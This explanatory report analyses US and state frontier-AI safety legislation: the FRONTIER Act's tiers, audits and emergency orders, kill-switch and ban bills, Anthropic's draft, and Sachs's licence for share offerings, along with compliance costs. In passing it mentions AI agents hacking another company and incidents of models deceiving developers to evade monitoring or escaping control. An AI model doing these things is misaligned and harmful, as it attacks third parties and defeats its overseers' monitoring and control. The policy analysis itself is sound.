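# Mandated packages of safety requirements for frontier AI developers: can they work?

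## What a mandated safety package is and how to judge its feasibility

A mandated safety package is a set of safety duties that a law imposes together on frontier AI developers, the companies that train the largest and most capable general-purpose models. Typical duties include testing a model for dangerous abilities, protecting it against theft, publishing a safety plan, letting outsiders check the work and reporting accidents. California and New York have enacted fairly light packages, and the European Union a broader one. The US Congress spent 2026 arguing over heavier ones. At the start of December, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) relayed a report that one sponsor of the leading House bill was still reworking it, perhaps without her Republican co-author.

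Whether a package can work depends partly on which duties it contains and what happens to a developer that fails to meet one.

### Three forms of package

The simplest package is a list of independent duties, each with its own penalty. A developer that fails one pays that penalty and keeps operating. The FRONTIER Act, the House bill just mentioned, mostly works this way. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), a violation costs up to $1 million a day. The government has a separate power to suspend a model, but only if it finds an imminent catastrophic risk, so a missed deadline would not be enough.

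Under a conditional package, a developer that fails any one duty loses a permission, such as the right to release a model. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a Senate bill from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, is an example. It would make federal testing compulsory and "condition deployment on compliance", according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Legisletter's *S. 2938* reports that a developer that released a covered model without complying would owe at least $1 million for each day of violation.

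The third form is either of the others plus a requirement that the developer insure itself, set money aside or pay a levy.

A hypothetical company, Tern Labs, shows how much the form matters. Tern has $400 million in the bank and a new model ready to ship on 1 March, which it expects to bring in $10 million a day. The law requires an outside audit by 1 February. The only problem at Tern is that its auditor is overbooked and delivers the report on 2 April, sixty days late.

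Under a list of independent duties with the FRONTIER Act's ceiling on fines, Tern owes at most $60 million. It ships on 1 March and takes in $320 million by the time the audit arrives, so it willingly treats the fine as a price. A conditional package delays the release by 32 days. Tern then loses, or at least postpones, the same $320 million, more than five times the maximum fine, although nobody has found anything unsafe about the model.

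Now let the conditional package also require Tern to prove, before release, that it could pay $1 billion in damages. Tern does this with an insurance policy, and the policy requires a current audit. The audit lapses, so the cover lapses, and one late report has become two failed duties. Tern cannot put up $1 billion from its own $400 million. Even after 2 April it has to wait for the insurer to restore the policy, and the insurer is under no statutory deadline. (Had the law asked for a levy instead, the late audit would have changed nothing on the money side.)

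### The terms a package uses

A compute threshold determines which companies the law covers. It counts the arithmetic operations used to train a model, and current US bills usually set it at 10^26. The bill text from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026) counts later fine-tuning along with the original training run, so a developer cannot stay under the threshold by splitting the work into stages. Training compute is a rough proxy for danger. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), an influential early white paper, proposed it as an initial way to identify which models to regulate, but warned that good data and new algorithms can also produce leading performance. Legislators therefore sometimes add tests of company size. The FRONTIER Act reserves its heaviest duties for developers with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI development spending,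 measured over three years.

A licence is permission from a public authority without which the activity is unlawful. The important difference from registration, which only requires notifying the authority, is that officials can refuse a licence. Writers on the subject blur the two. *Licensing Frontier AI Development* (Smith, 2024), for example, describes licensing as a system in which developers register with a government body and then follow the practices it requires. Smith also points out that a licence can apply to the data centre, the training run or the release, and that a rule covering only release would miss a theft during training.

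An upfront duty is one that a developer must meet before it may begin the regulated activity. It need not involve a licence. The Secure AI Act, a 2026 Senate bill, would give the National Security Agency access to a frontier model at least 21 days before release. The law firm King & Spalding notes that the bill would not require government approval or oblige the developer to fix anything.

Outside checks also differ in what they test. In a compliance audit, an outsider checks whether a developer did what its published safety framework promised. In verification of adequacy, the outsider judges whether that framework, if followed, is good enough. If a framework requires only one weak test a year, a developer that runs it every year passes the audit but should fail the verification. Under the FRONTIER Act, large developers would undergo an annual compliance audit, and very large ones would also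 retain an independent verification organisation (IVO), a private body that the government licenses to judge adequacy. King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, favours this design because it keeps detailed technical standards out of the statute, where they would become outdated. But it leaves the benchmark vague. An IVO would have to decide whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, and the bill's summary gives no method for weighing them.

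A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a particular system is acceptably safe for a particular use. It puts the burden of proof on the developer. Passing a fixed list of tests is weaker evidence of safety, because the list may omit whatever makes the model dangerous. Smith's suggestion that a release licence should depend on "demonstrating that a model would behave in a safe manner" comes close to requiring a safety case.

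Financial responsibility is a duty to prove in advance, through insurance, a bond or assets, that one can pay for harm. Legislators impose it because the threat of a lawsuit does too little to deter "judgment-proof" firms, which could not pay for all the damage they might cause. Suppose an accident would do $10 billion in damage, the company responsible has $2 billion in assets, and a safeguard would lower the probability of the accident by one percentage point. The safeguard is worth $100 million to society but only $20 million to the company, because the company cannot lose more than it owns. If the safeguard costs $50 million, a company that counts only its own losses will not buy it.

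### Why in advance and together, and why not

The usual way to regulate a new product is to let companies sell it and make them pay for any harm it causes. That works poorly when nobody can repair the harm or pay for it. The FRONTIER Act's definition of catastrophic risk starts at 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. Anderljung and colleagues add three reasons why this approach works poorly for frontier AI in particular. Dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly and go unnoticed without intensive testing. Developers cannot reliably stop people from misusing a model once it is in wide use. And once a thief copies a model or a developer posts it openly, no court order can undo its spread.

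A mandated package imposes duties together because one safeguard often depends on another. The same white paper would have developers assess a model's risks, submit to outside scrutiny, decide on release according to the assessed risk, and then monitor the model and reassess it. Developers would have no basis for the release decision without the assessment, and even a careful decision would protect nobody if the model had already leaked.

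These arguments gained considerable political weight in 2026, when AI agents from OpenAI hacked another technology company, Hugging Face. In November, three House members from both parties published the outline of another bill. Celeste Maloy, the Republican among them, argues in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) that companies should be able to "show they've done their homework" before their systems are widely used.

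There are serious objections too, including cost. President Trump wrote in September that regulation, if "strongly implemented", would drive the industry's leaders "into oblivion and bankruptcy", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Whether that is true depends on how much compliance would cost. At least one of those leaders, Anthropic, seems unafraid of some regulation. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reported in October that the company has been circulating its own draft bill. A related objection is delay, since a developer earns nothing from a model while waiting for approval, and competitors abroad may not have to wait.

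The feasibility of a mandated package also depends on the state of safety testing. Koonin (2026), in *Regulating AI Development*, thinks safety tests as a condition of release are unlikely to be effective because the risks are so broad, the uses of a model so flexible, and the technology so quick to change. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, an opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, starts from much the same premise, that adequate tests do not exist yet, but recommends making verification compulsory and licensing private verifiers, which it argues can build the science fast. The immaturity of testing therefore does not settle by itself whether a mandate is feasible, but it counts heavily against a law that makes release depend on passing a test that does not yet exist.

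The last common objection is that heavy duties protect the companies already at the top. Stanford HAI's *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* warns that licensing could concentrate market power among a few well-resourced firms. Anderljung, Schuett and Trager, in their summary of *Frontier AI Regulation*, a white paper they co-wrote, reply that a frontier model is likely to cost hundreds of millions of dollars in computing anyway, so the rules would affect only a handful of rich companies. They also admit that some of their co-authors worked for such companies, and call suspicion about this healthy. Their reply works well for small start-ups but less well for a company that is about to become large. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), a critique of a regulatory blueprint that OpenAI published in June, describes the audit and evaluation duties as a tollbooth at the point where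 a start-up enters the frontier tier.

### Four tests of feasibility

People who call a package infeasible may mean that the science is missing, that companies would go broke, that the agency couldn't handle the work or that Congress would never vote for it. These problems have different remedies. *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024) separately considers whether the technical means of compliance exist and whether institutions can run the scheme, and deliberately sets politics aside. Someone designing a law has to consider politics and money too.

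**Can developers meet the duties with known methods?** Guha and colleagues define technical feasibility as the availability of agreed technical solutions, and it can differ between duties in the same package. Khan rates publication of safety frameworks as nearly ready to enact, since the major companies already publish them and California and the EU supply templates. She finds no agreed way to measure loss of control or recursive self-improvement (AI systems speeding up the development of their successors). One impossible duty amounts to a ban in a conditional package, whereas in a list it leads to fines or, more likely, quiet non-enforcement.

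**Can the firms pay?** The test is whether the poorest firm above the threshold can pay. Tern could have paid for its audit many times over and could also have absorbed a $60 million fine, but it could not have found $1 billion in cover at short notice.

**Can the authority administer the package?** Stanford HAI says licensing would need a dedicated agency, eligibility criteria and standards for pre-release evaluation, which would take months or years to establish. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill would have the Department of Energy begin its evaluations within 90 days of enactment, which looks optimistic. Capacity matters even where officials cannot refuse a release. OpenAI's blueprint would require evaluation by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal office, but developers could release their models if the office missed its deadline. Khan concludes that the requirement would constrain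 developers only as far as the office's staffing and tools allow. If a late evaluation blocked release instead, understaffing would have the effect of a moratorium.

**Can legislators pass the law, and will it last?** CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state and international rules through June 2026, found that the most demanding state bills had failed while more modest ones had become law. The midterm elections have since given Democrats majorities in both houses, but Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) still considers the scope and timing of any law uncertain under divided government. Breadth also makes a bill harder to pass. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) explains that the FRONTIER Act began as part of a 269-page draft, which would have gone to as many as eight House committees if filed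 whole. Keeping a policy in place is harder still. President Biden issued an executive order on AI in 2023, and his successor rescinded it in January 2025.

A package can pass one of these tests and fail another. A duty to prove that a model will never escape control might be impossible to meet with present methods, even if the largest developers could afford it and voters supported it. An annual audit may be technically straightforward and cost little compared with training, but legislators may still reject it. A third-party audit requirement was removed from New York's frontier law before it was signed, after fierce opposition. Illinois lawmakers have since approved a bill that includes one.

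## Listing the parts: packages proposed or in force

The FRONTIER Act is 74 pages long, too long to judge all at once. It is easier to judge one duty at a time, by asking who owes it, when it is due, who decides whether the developer has met it, and what happens if the developer fails to meet it.

One clause of a statute often contains several duties, so splitting a package into its parts takes some care. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a large developer must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a safety framework. Anyone can check whether a company has published a framework, but checking whether it complies takes an auditor with access to internal records. Both failures carry the same maximum fine, $1 million a day, so a company that publishes a demanding framework risks more fines than one that publishes an easy one. Listing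 "safety framework" as a single item would hide this incentive to publish an easy one.

The answers to the last question also show whether a package is a plain list of independent duties or at least partly conditional.

The same questions apply to ten American packages. Three are state laws: California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. Five are federal bills or drafts: the FRONTIER Act, the Hawley–Blumenthal Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, the AI Kill Switch Act, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act and a text that Anthropic has circulated. The ninth is a voluntary accord that six companies signed at the White House in September 2026. The tenth is a proposal by the economist Jeffrey D. Sachs, published in October on the progressive news site Common Dreams, to make frontier developers obtain a federal licence before selling shares to the public.

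| Package and part | Who owes it | When it falls due | Who judges | What failure costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act: registration and fee | Large and very large developers | Before developing, deploying or operating a model | Nobody; the Commerce Department receives the filing | $10,000 a day |
| FRONTIER Act: transparency report | All frontier developers | Before or at release | Federal and participating state attorneys general | Up to $1 million a day |
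| FRONTIER Act: incident report | All frontier developers | Within 72 hours | Commerce Department | Up to $1 million a day |
| FRONTIER Act: safety framework and yearly audit | Large and very large developers | One year after enactment, or 90 days after reaching the tier | Outside auditor, for compliance only | Up to $1 million a day |
| FRONTIER Act: IVO assessment | Very large developers | One year after the first usable IVO licence, or 90 days after reaching the tier | IVO, for adequacy | Up to $1 million a day for not taking part; no set penalty for a bad result |
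| FRONTIER Act: emergency order | Any frontier developer | On receipt of the order | Secretary of Commerce, then a federal court | Use of the model; up to $10 million a day for defiance, and prison if wilful |
| California, New York and Illinois laws | Mainly large developers | At release, after incidents and on a continuing basis | State authorities; in Illinois also an outside auditor | Fines |
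| AI Risk Evaluation Act | Developers of advanced systems | Before release | Department of Energy | Lawful release; at least $1 million a day |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Developers earning at least $500 million a year from a covered model | Continuously, and when ordered | Department of Homeland Security | Up to $20 million a day for defying an order |
| Anthropic's draft | The largest developers | On a continuing basis, with regular outside reviews | Registered evaluators; a federal judge for any halt | In extreme cases, use of the model |
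| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Anyone building superintelligence; developers of advanced AI | At once | A new federal regulator | Permission to develop |
| White House accord | Six signatory companies | No legal deadline | Outside auditor and board committee | Nothing in law |
| Sachs's share-offering licence | Frontier developers | Before a public offering | A federal licensing body | The offering, and possibly training or release |

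### The FRONTIER Act's tiers

Six sponsors, three from each party, introduced the FRONTIER Act as H.R. 9925 on 23 July 2026, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). The July text sorts developers into three tiers. A frontier developer is any entity that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. A large frontier developer has also taken in more than $50 million in gross revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. A very large frontier developer has taken in more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion. These figures cover the previous 36 months, include affiliated companies and are recalculated on the first of each month. Each tier also carries the duties of the tiers below it.

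A developer must exceed both the revenue and the spending figure to move up a tier. A laboratory that has spent $12 billion but sold almost nothing, because it keeps its models for its own research, would stay in the bottom tier and need no framework, audit or IVO, even if its models were as capable as anyone's. With $3 billion in revenue, it would reach the middle tier and still need no IVO. The revenue test spares companies that cannot afford compliance, but it also spares this laboratory, which can afford to spend $12 billion on AI.

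Replacing "and" with "or" would close the gap. Anthropic's June 2026 policy framework, the basis for its draft bill, does this. It covers developers of very large models whose annual AI revenue exceeds $500 million or whose annual spending on AI research exceeds $1 billion (Baker Botts, *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill*, 2026).

Under the FRONTIER Act, a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would review the thresholds at least every two years and could raise them by regulation, but not lower them. If better algorithms allowed someone to train a dangerous model with 10^25 operations, Congress would have to pass another law to cover it.

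### What each tier owes

Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new or substantially modified model. The report covers intended uses, restrictions, and the results of any catastrophic-risk assessments the developer carried out under its framework. A developer in the bottom tier doesn't have to have a framework, so that part of its report may be empty. Every developer must also notify the Under Secretary within 72 hours of having good reason to believe a critical safety incident has occurred. Such incidents include theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), loss of control, and a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring. If lives are at imminent risk, the developer must tell law enforcement within 24 hours.

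A large developer must also have a safety framework that explains how the company sets its risk thresholds, decides whether to release models or use them internally, protects its weights and brings in outsiders to assess its safeguards. The company chooses the thresholds, subject to minimum requirements that the Under Secretary writes. An outside firm audits compliance each year. Neither company may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. Every three months, unless the Under Secretary agrees to another schedule, the developer also sends the government a summary of the catastrophic risks from its internal use of frontier models, including models it has never released.

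A very large developer must also retain an IVO. At least every six months, the IVO reports to the government and the developer at the same time on whether the developer's safeguards are adequate. The developer has 14 days to describe what it will do about any recommendations, and the IVO has another seven days to judge that response. By day 30, the government has the developer's formal reply and the public has a redacted copy of the assessment. An IVO that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must refer it to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.

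The bill's weak point is the case where an IVO finds both a developer's safeguards and its planned response inadequate, but judges that no catastrophe is imminent. The bill fines developers for failing to hire an IVO, give it access, respond on time or publish the report, but it does not expressly require them to carry out the IVO's recommendations. The Under Secretary must write rules on "circumstances mandating corrective action", which might fill the gap, but the list of violations that carry a fine does not mention them. So an IVO's findings may influence developers mainly by embarrassing them. That could still be a strong incentive for a company with investors and large customers, but it is much weaker than the word "licensed" suggests, because the IVO holds the licence and the developer never needs one.

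### Dates, upfront duties and money

If the bill became law on 1 July 2027, the Under Secretary would have 180 days, until 28 December, to finish three sets of rules. These would set minimum requirements for frameworks, govern the licensing of IVOs, and define which changes to a model or framework are large enough to trigger new duties. Large developers' frameworks would be due by 1 July 2028, about six months after the rules, and that deadline would not move if the rules were late. The developers would also have to retain their first auditor by that date, even if they had finished their frameworks only the day before.

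IVO assessments have a separate timetable. A very large developer has a year to retain an IVO, starting from the day the Under Secretary first licenses one with room for a client. If that day were 1 July 2028, the developer could wait until 1 July 2029, and the first six-monthly report might arrive on 1 January 2030, two and a half years after enactment. If the office never licensed a suitable IVO, the duty would never begin. This rule protects developers from having to hire an assessor that does not exist, but it leaves the public without the bill's only regular check on adequacy.

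The bill requires very little upfront, and the clearest case is registration. Starting a year after enactment, a large developer "may not develop, deploy, or operate a frontier model" without a current disclosure statement and payment of a fee. The statement lists the company's names, offices, contacts and main owners. The Under Secretary cannot refuse it on safety grounds, so this is registration rather than a licence. Oddly, the only duty the bill words as a precondition carries the smallest fine, $10,000 a day. Tern Labs, the hypothetical company whose model earns $10 million a day, could pay a year of these fines with less than nine hours' income. The Attorney General can also seek an injunction, which would worry the company more than the fines.

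The transparency report is the other upfront duty, though a developer can publish it at release. For a confidential deployment, the developer may delay publication on security grounds if it sends the report to the Under Secretary. The framework, the audit and the IVO's reports are due on a schedule that doesn't depend on releases, so a developer with an overdue audit may still release a model and pay the fine.

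The bill requires no one to buy insurance, post a bond, hold minimum assets or contribute to a compensation fund. A developer pays its auditor, its IVO, a registration fee large enough to cover the cost of registration, and any fines. The bill also makes an IVO immune from claims arising from a catastrophe involving a model it assessed, unless the victim proves by clear and convincing evidence that the IVO's wilful misconduct caused death or serious physical injury. There are good reasons to shield a small assessor from a trillion-dollar claim, but the immunity leaves victims more dependent on the developer's own assets and any insurance it has bought voluntarily.

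### Emergency orders

The conditional part of the FRONTIER Act is the emergency order, which lets the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the training, release or internal use of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill defines "imminent" as "present or impending" and does not specify a probability or a number of days.

The Secretary starts with a provisional order, based on a preliminary determination. The developer normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the Secretary finds that the danger leaves no time. The developer then has ten days to request a hearing. The Secretary must decide within 30 days of the request and bears the burden of justifying the order. The provisional order lasts at most 45 days. To keep the model off the market longer, the Secretary must make a full written finding and issue a final order, which lasts 90 days.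 The two orders can stop a model for 135 days before the Secretary has to justify a renewal on current facts.

Courts may not review a provisional order until a final one follows, except on constitutional claims. For up to 45 days, a developer with any other objection can appeal only to the department that stopped it. This lets the Secretary act quickly, but it is dangerous if the Secretary holds a grudge. Congress would receive a copy of every order within three days, which is some protection.

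An order normally covers modified versions of the model and later models trained in substantial part on its outputs, so a company could not avoid the order by releasing a similar model under another name. A company that defies an order faces penalties of up to $10 million a day, which is what Tern earns daily, and a person who wilfully breaks one can go to prison for up to ten years.

### The state laws

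California's SB 53, enacted in 2025 after the governor had vetoed the stricter SB 1047, resembles the FRONTIER Act's lower two tiers without the audit. Companies that train a model with more than 10^26 operations and have more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a safety framework and follow it. Frontier developers must publish a report with each new model and tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about critical safety incidents, generally within 15 days. Fines reach $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act shortens the reporting period to 72 hours and allows fines of up to $3 million for a repeat violation. Illinois's SB 315 adds the third-party audit that New York dropped. None of the three requires official approval before a model is released.

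The FRONTIER Act would displace much of this. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, its pre-emption clause, which would override state law, targets "closely related" statutes, and the office names these three as examples. States could no longer impose new duties on developers concerning catastrophic-risk disclosure, outside verification or incident reporting. They would keep general laws, rules for businesses that use AI, protections for minors and control of their own purchasing.

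The clause does not reserve insurance for the federal government, so a state could apparently still require frontier developers to insure themselves, although a court would have to decide. A state law that made coverage depend on an outside safety audit would be harder to defend, because the clause bars states from imposing new audit requirements. That would be awkward for the state, since an insurer will probably want an audit before it quotes a price.

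### Bills that test, switch off or ban

The AI Risk Evaluation Act, a Senate bill, has fewer parts but a stricter condition for release, because developers could not lawfully release a covered model without complying with the Department of Energy's tests for dangerous behaviour. Legisletter reports that the bill's minimum fine is $1 million a day, which is the maximum under the FRONTIER Act, a House bill. Tern would owe at least $30 million under the Senate bill for thirty days of violation, but the minimum fine would not stop it because it would earn $300 million in that time. The Act would keep Tern's model off the market only if a court imposed much more than the minimum or ordered Tern to withdraw the model.

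The AI Kill Switch Act covers what happens after release. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it as H.R. 9917 (U.S. House of Representatives, *AI Kill Switch Act*, 2026) on the same day as the FRONTIER Act. Developers of the most powerful systems would have to maintain the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut them down. Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) says the Secretary of Homeland Security could order any of these steps in consultation with the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. Tom's Hardware's *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill* gives the revenue threshold as $500 million a year from a covered model and the maximum fine for defying an order as $20 million a day.

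This would complement the FRONTIER Act, since an order to suspend a model would achieve little if the developer couldn't reliably switch it off. But the two bills might conflict over who gives the order. The FRONTIER Act allows federal officials to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk only through its own procedure. A Homeland Security order on those grounds would be unenforceable unless the law behind it expressly referred to the FRONTIER Act's emergency section. Anyone who wanted to enact both bills would have to add that reference or give the power to a single department.

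*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would go much further. It would permanently ban superintelligence, which it defines to include systems that match or exceed human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks and systems able to plan and execute the disempowerment of humanity. It would also pause development of other advanced AI until a new federal body, which MeriTalk describes as a cabinet-level agency, had clear rules and a process for reviewing models. MeriTalk reported on 3 September that Sanders had introduced the bill, but *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, published by Sanders' office the same day, calls it forthcoming.

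Developers can do nothing to end the pause, which lasts until the government has built an agency. In other conditional packages, a company regains its permission by passing a test or producing a document. A hostile administration could prolong the pause by leaving the agency's posts empty, though that may appeal to supporters who want a long pause. Some people would also argue that current models already meet the definition because they match human performance across a broad range of tasks, in which case the permanent ban might cover systems that the sponsors meant only to pause.

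### Anthropic's draft and the White House accord

Anthropic's draft shares most of its duties with the FRONTIER Act. Covered developers would test for serious risks, publish safety plans and model reports, and report major incidents to the Commerce Department. The draft would also protect whistleblowers, a subject on which the FRONTIER Act has no section. Outside evaluators would regularly review each developer and its models. They would have to register with the department, whereas the House bill requires an IVO to have a licence.

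The two texts differ most over who can stop a model. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary acts and a court may review the decision later. Baker Botts reports that under Anthropic's draft, the department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to halt the model, and no other agency could suspend it. The harm threshold is nearly the same in both texts. Under Anthropic's draft, the risk must be foreseeable and near-term, and must come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. The FRONTIER Act's list is longer and includes chemical and nuclear weapons.

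A developer that has done nothing wrong would much prefer that a judge decide. But a dangerous model would stay in use during the legal dispute. Much would depend on whether a judge could order a temporary halt within hours.

The White House accord includes some of the same measures but is not legally binding. The Associated Press (2026) reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to "self-police" AI development* that it provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. On paper, this resembles the FRONTIER Act's audit duty, but a signatory could dismiss its auditor without breaking the law or being fined, and a company that did not sign has no obligations under the accord. Legislators may still find the accord useful as evidence that six companies consider such audits possible.

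### A licence to sell shares

Sachs's proposal is the fullest attempt to combine safety duties, official permission and financing. Common Dreams published the essay, and a later report on the site, *Naomi Klein and Illana Glaser Have a Message*, confirms his authorship by attributing passages to him.

Sachs is responding to Anthropic's planned initial public offering. Citing press reports, he says the company aims to raise more than $100 billion at a valuation near $2 trillion, and notes that the company warns investors in its draft prospectus of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". His argument starts from limited liability, the rule that shareholders can lose no more than they invested. He regards this as a privilege the state grants on the understanding that insurance, regulation or compensation will deal with the harm a company does to others. Nobody can compensate the victims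 of an existential catastrophe afterwards, so he argues that the state should evaluate the risk, and have the power to stop the activity, before it lets the company sell limited-liability shares to the public.

Sachs also has a practical reason for acting before the sale. Anthropic has reportedly committed at least $518 billion to computing over the next decade, and about 80 percent of that, roughly $414 billion, is non-cancellable. This is about four times the planned offering. Managers would find it very hard to pause with those bills to pay and quarterly forecasts to meet. Once pension funds and index funds held the shares, millions of households would also have a stake in preventing a slowdown. Index funds could hold the shares soon after the sale. Naomi Klein and Ilana Glazer, who want to stop the offerings altogether, point out that Nasdaq let SpaceX's shares enter index funds without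 the usual one-year wait, and might do the same for Anthropic and OpenAI.

Sachs's Common Dreams essay proposes three steps. First, the Securities and Exchange Commission would delay an offering until the company discloses its products' risks, who would bear the cost of a catastrophe, what insurance exists, and whether its computing contracts allow a safety pause without penalty. The commission can delay an offering but cannot block it on the grounds that the business is dangerous. Second, the outgoing Congress would impose a moratorium on public offerings by frontier developers. Third, the new Congress, which convenes on 3 January 2027, would have a hundred days, until mid-April, to make any such offering conditional on a federal licence.

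The licence would have three requirements:

- independent evaluation before a model's deployment
- an enforceable public power to pause training or deployment, which no "take-or-pay" contract (one that charges the buyer whether or not it uses the service) could override
- "insurance and compensation funds scaled to plausible harms"

Sachs also wants Congress to consider making executives and directors personally liable, under civil and criminal law, if they certify a model as safe without due care or override safety findings. Neither the company nor its insurers would be allowed to pay on their behalf.

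He has precedents for the link to finance. Congress has in the past required regulators' approval before railroads, utility holding companies and electric utilities could issue securities, and for electric utilities some such approval remains necessary. The incentive would also be far stronger than an ordinary fine. At $1 million a day, a developer would need about 274 years to accumulate $100 billion in penalties. (A refused licence would not destroy the $100 billion, of course. It would deprive the company of the money until it qualified or found another source.)

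Private and foreign state funding leaves a serious gap, because a developer that raised its capital from private investors or a foreign government's fund would make no public offering and need no licence. Sachs would extend the requirement to the frontier work of companies already on the stock market, such as Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta. Refusing permission for a first offering cannot affect these companies because they have already made theirs, so they would need a different sanction, such as losing the right to train or deploy. The law would then amount to a general operating licence, and it would be simpler to apply it to private companies as well.

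Timing is also a difficulty, because a company goes public only once but releases models continually. If a developer qualified in April and its next model failed evaluation in September, the government could not make it return the investors' money. It would then have only the power to pause. Sachs's phrase about overriding contracts also doesn't specify who would bear the cost. If Anthropic had to pause but still pay for non-cancellable computing, it would owe about $41 billion in an average year for machines it might not be able to use. If the law excused the payment, the loss would fall on data centre owners, who would presumably charge more for future contracts or decline to build.

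The essay is a sketch, and it does not name the licensing agency, set a standard for the evaluation or give a default rule for late decisions. Sachs expects the delay to last a few months, or indefinitely if the disclosures are bad enough, and warns that no administration should use the licence to extract favours, such as unrestricted military access to models. But an official who can hold up $100 billion without a deadline or a written standard would be well placed to demand them.

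By Sachs's reasoning, no fund could compensate for an existential catastrophe, so the "plausible harms" in the insurance requirement must mean disasters after which there is still someone to pay compensation and someone to receive it. Even for those disasters, a poorer company could be unable to get the required cover. Suppose Tern, with its $400 million, must show $1 billion in cover before it may sell shares, and the insurer wants $500 million in premium and collateral. Tern would need money from the share sale to buy the insurance it must have before the sale. A statute could avoid this by letting the insurer commit in advance and start the cover when the sale closes, with the premium coming out of the proceeds.

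## Working out what a package costs and who can bear it

For Tern Labs, the hypothetical developer with the overbooked auditor, the audit was cheap and the wait for it was expensive. An estimate that stopped at the auditor's fee would miss most of the cost. A fuller estimate has four lines:

- set-up: writing the first safety framework, building tests and improving security
- running costs: each year's staff, tests, audits and reports
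- delay: income or progress that the developer loses while it waits
- displaced work: whatever its people and computers would have produced if the law had not given them something else to do

The estimate should include only the costs a package adds to what developers already spend. The major developers already publish safety frameworks, so a duty to publish one costs them little more than some lawyers' time, but a newcomer might have to hire a team.

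### Set-up and running costs

Researchers often take their compliance cost figures from early estimates for the EU AI Act. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) cites a 2021 estimate by Laurer and colleagues that compliance could account for up to 17 percent of the total cost of an AI system. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) instead says the Act would add at most 17 percent to development costs, and also gives a maximum of €400,000 for some systems and models. For a model that costs $100 million to develop before compliance, the first version puts the maximum compliance cost at about $20.5 million and the second at $17 million.

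These figures are not much use for frontier models. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) puts the cost of training with 10^26 operations, the usual US threshold, at around $100 million. On such a model, €400,000 would be less than half of one percent. The two maximums, €400,000 and 17 percent, match only for a project that costs about €2.4 million, a small fraction of the cost of a frontier model. The 17 percent estimate also dates from 2021, so it can't include the duties that legislators later added for generative models. The EU was still scrambling to fit those models into the Act in 2023, according to CSIS.

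Estimating the cost of each duty separately is safer, because the costs grow with different things. A developer pays for a compliance audit once a year, whatever it releases, but it must prepare a transparency report for every release. Anthropic's draft prospectus, as quoted by Common Dreams, describes a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of product launches. If each report and the testing behind it cost $500,000 (an invented figure), a developer with ten launches a year would pay $5 million. The number of reports would also depend on regulators. Under the FRONTIER Act, adding a feature to a model can count as a substantial modification, which requires another report, and the Commerce Department has yet to write the criteria.

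The cost of securing model weights depends mostly on which thieves the developer has to stop. Keeping out a dishonest contractor is much cheaper than keeping out a foreign intelligence service. A developer would buy some protection without any law, since a thief with the weights could sell the same model without paying to train it. An estimate of the law's cost should include only the cost of the additional protection it requires. Nobody can calculate this additional cost for the FRONTIER Act yet, because a later regulation will set the minimum requirements for frameworks.

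The Congressional Budget Office normally estimates a federal bill's cost after a committee has approved it, and also says whether the cost of the bill's requirements for private companies exceeds a threshold set in law. Saxena reported that the FRONTIER Act was still waiting for a hearing in mid-September. A drafter who can't wait for an official estimate can ask auditors for quotes and developers for staffing estimates. Developers have a reason to exaggerate their needs, so it helps to ask what they already spend.

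### A programme of $20 million a year

To compare the burden of the same programme on companies of different sizes, suppose compliance costs $20 million a year: $10 million for 25 staff, $3 million for computing and contractors, $2 million for the compliance audit and $5 million for the IVO. The yearly figures below are a third of the FRONTIER Act's 36-month thresholds.

| | Company at the "very large" threshold | Company at the "large" threshold |
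|---|---|---|
| AI spending per year | $3.33 billion | $333 million |
| Revenue per year | $1.67 billion | $16.7 million |
| Programme as a share of AI spending | 0.6% | 6% |
| Programme as a share of revenue | 1.2% | 120% |

A cost of 120 percent of revenue would be unpleasant but probably not fatal for a company that spends $333 million a year on AI and earns $17 million. Its investors already fund most of its spending, and they would have to provide 6 percent more. The bill also exempts this company from the IVO requirement, which lowers the cost of its programme to $15 million, or 4.5 percent of AI spending and 90 percent of revenue.

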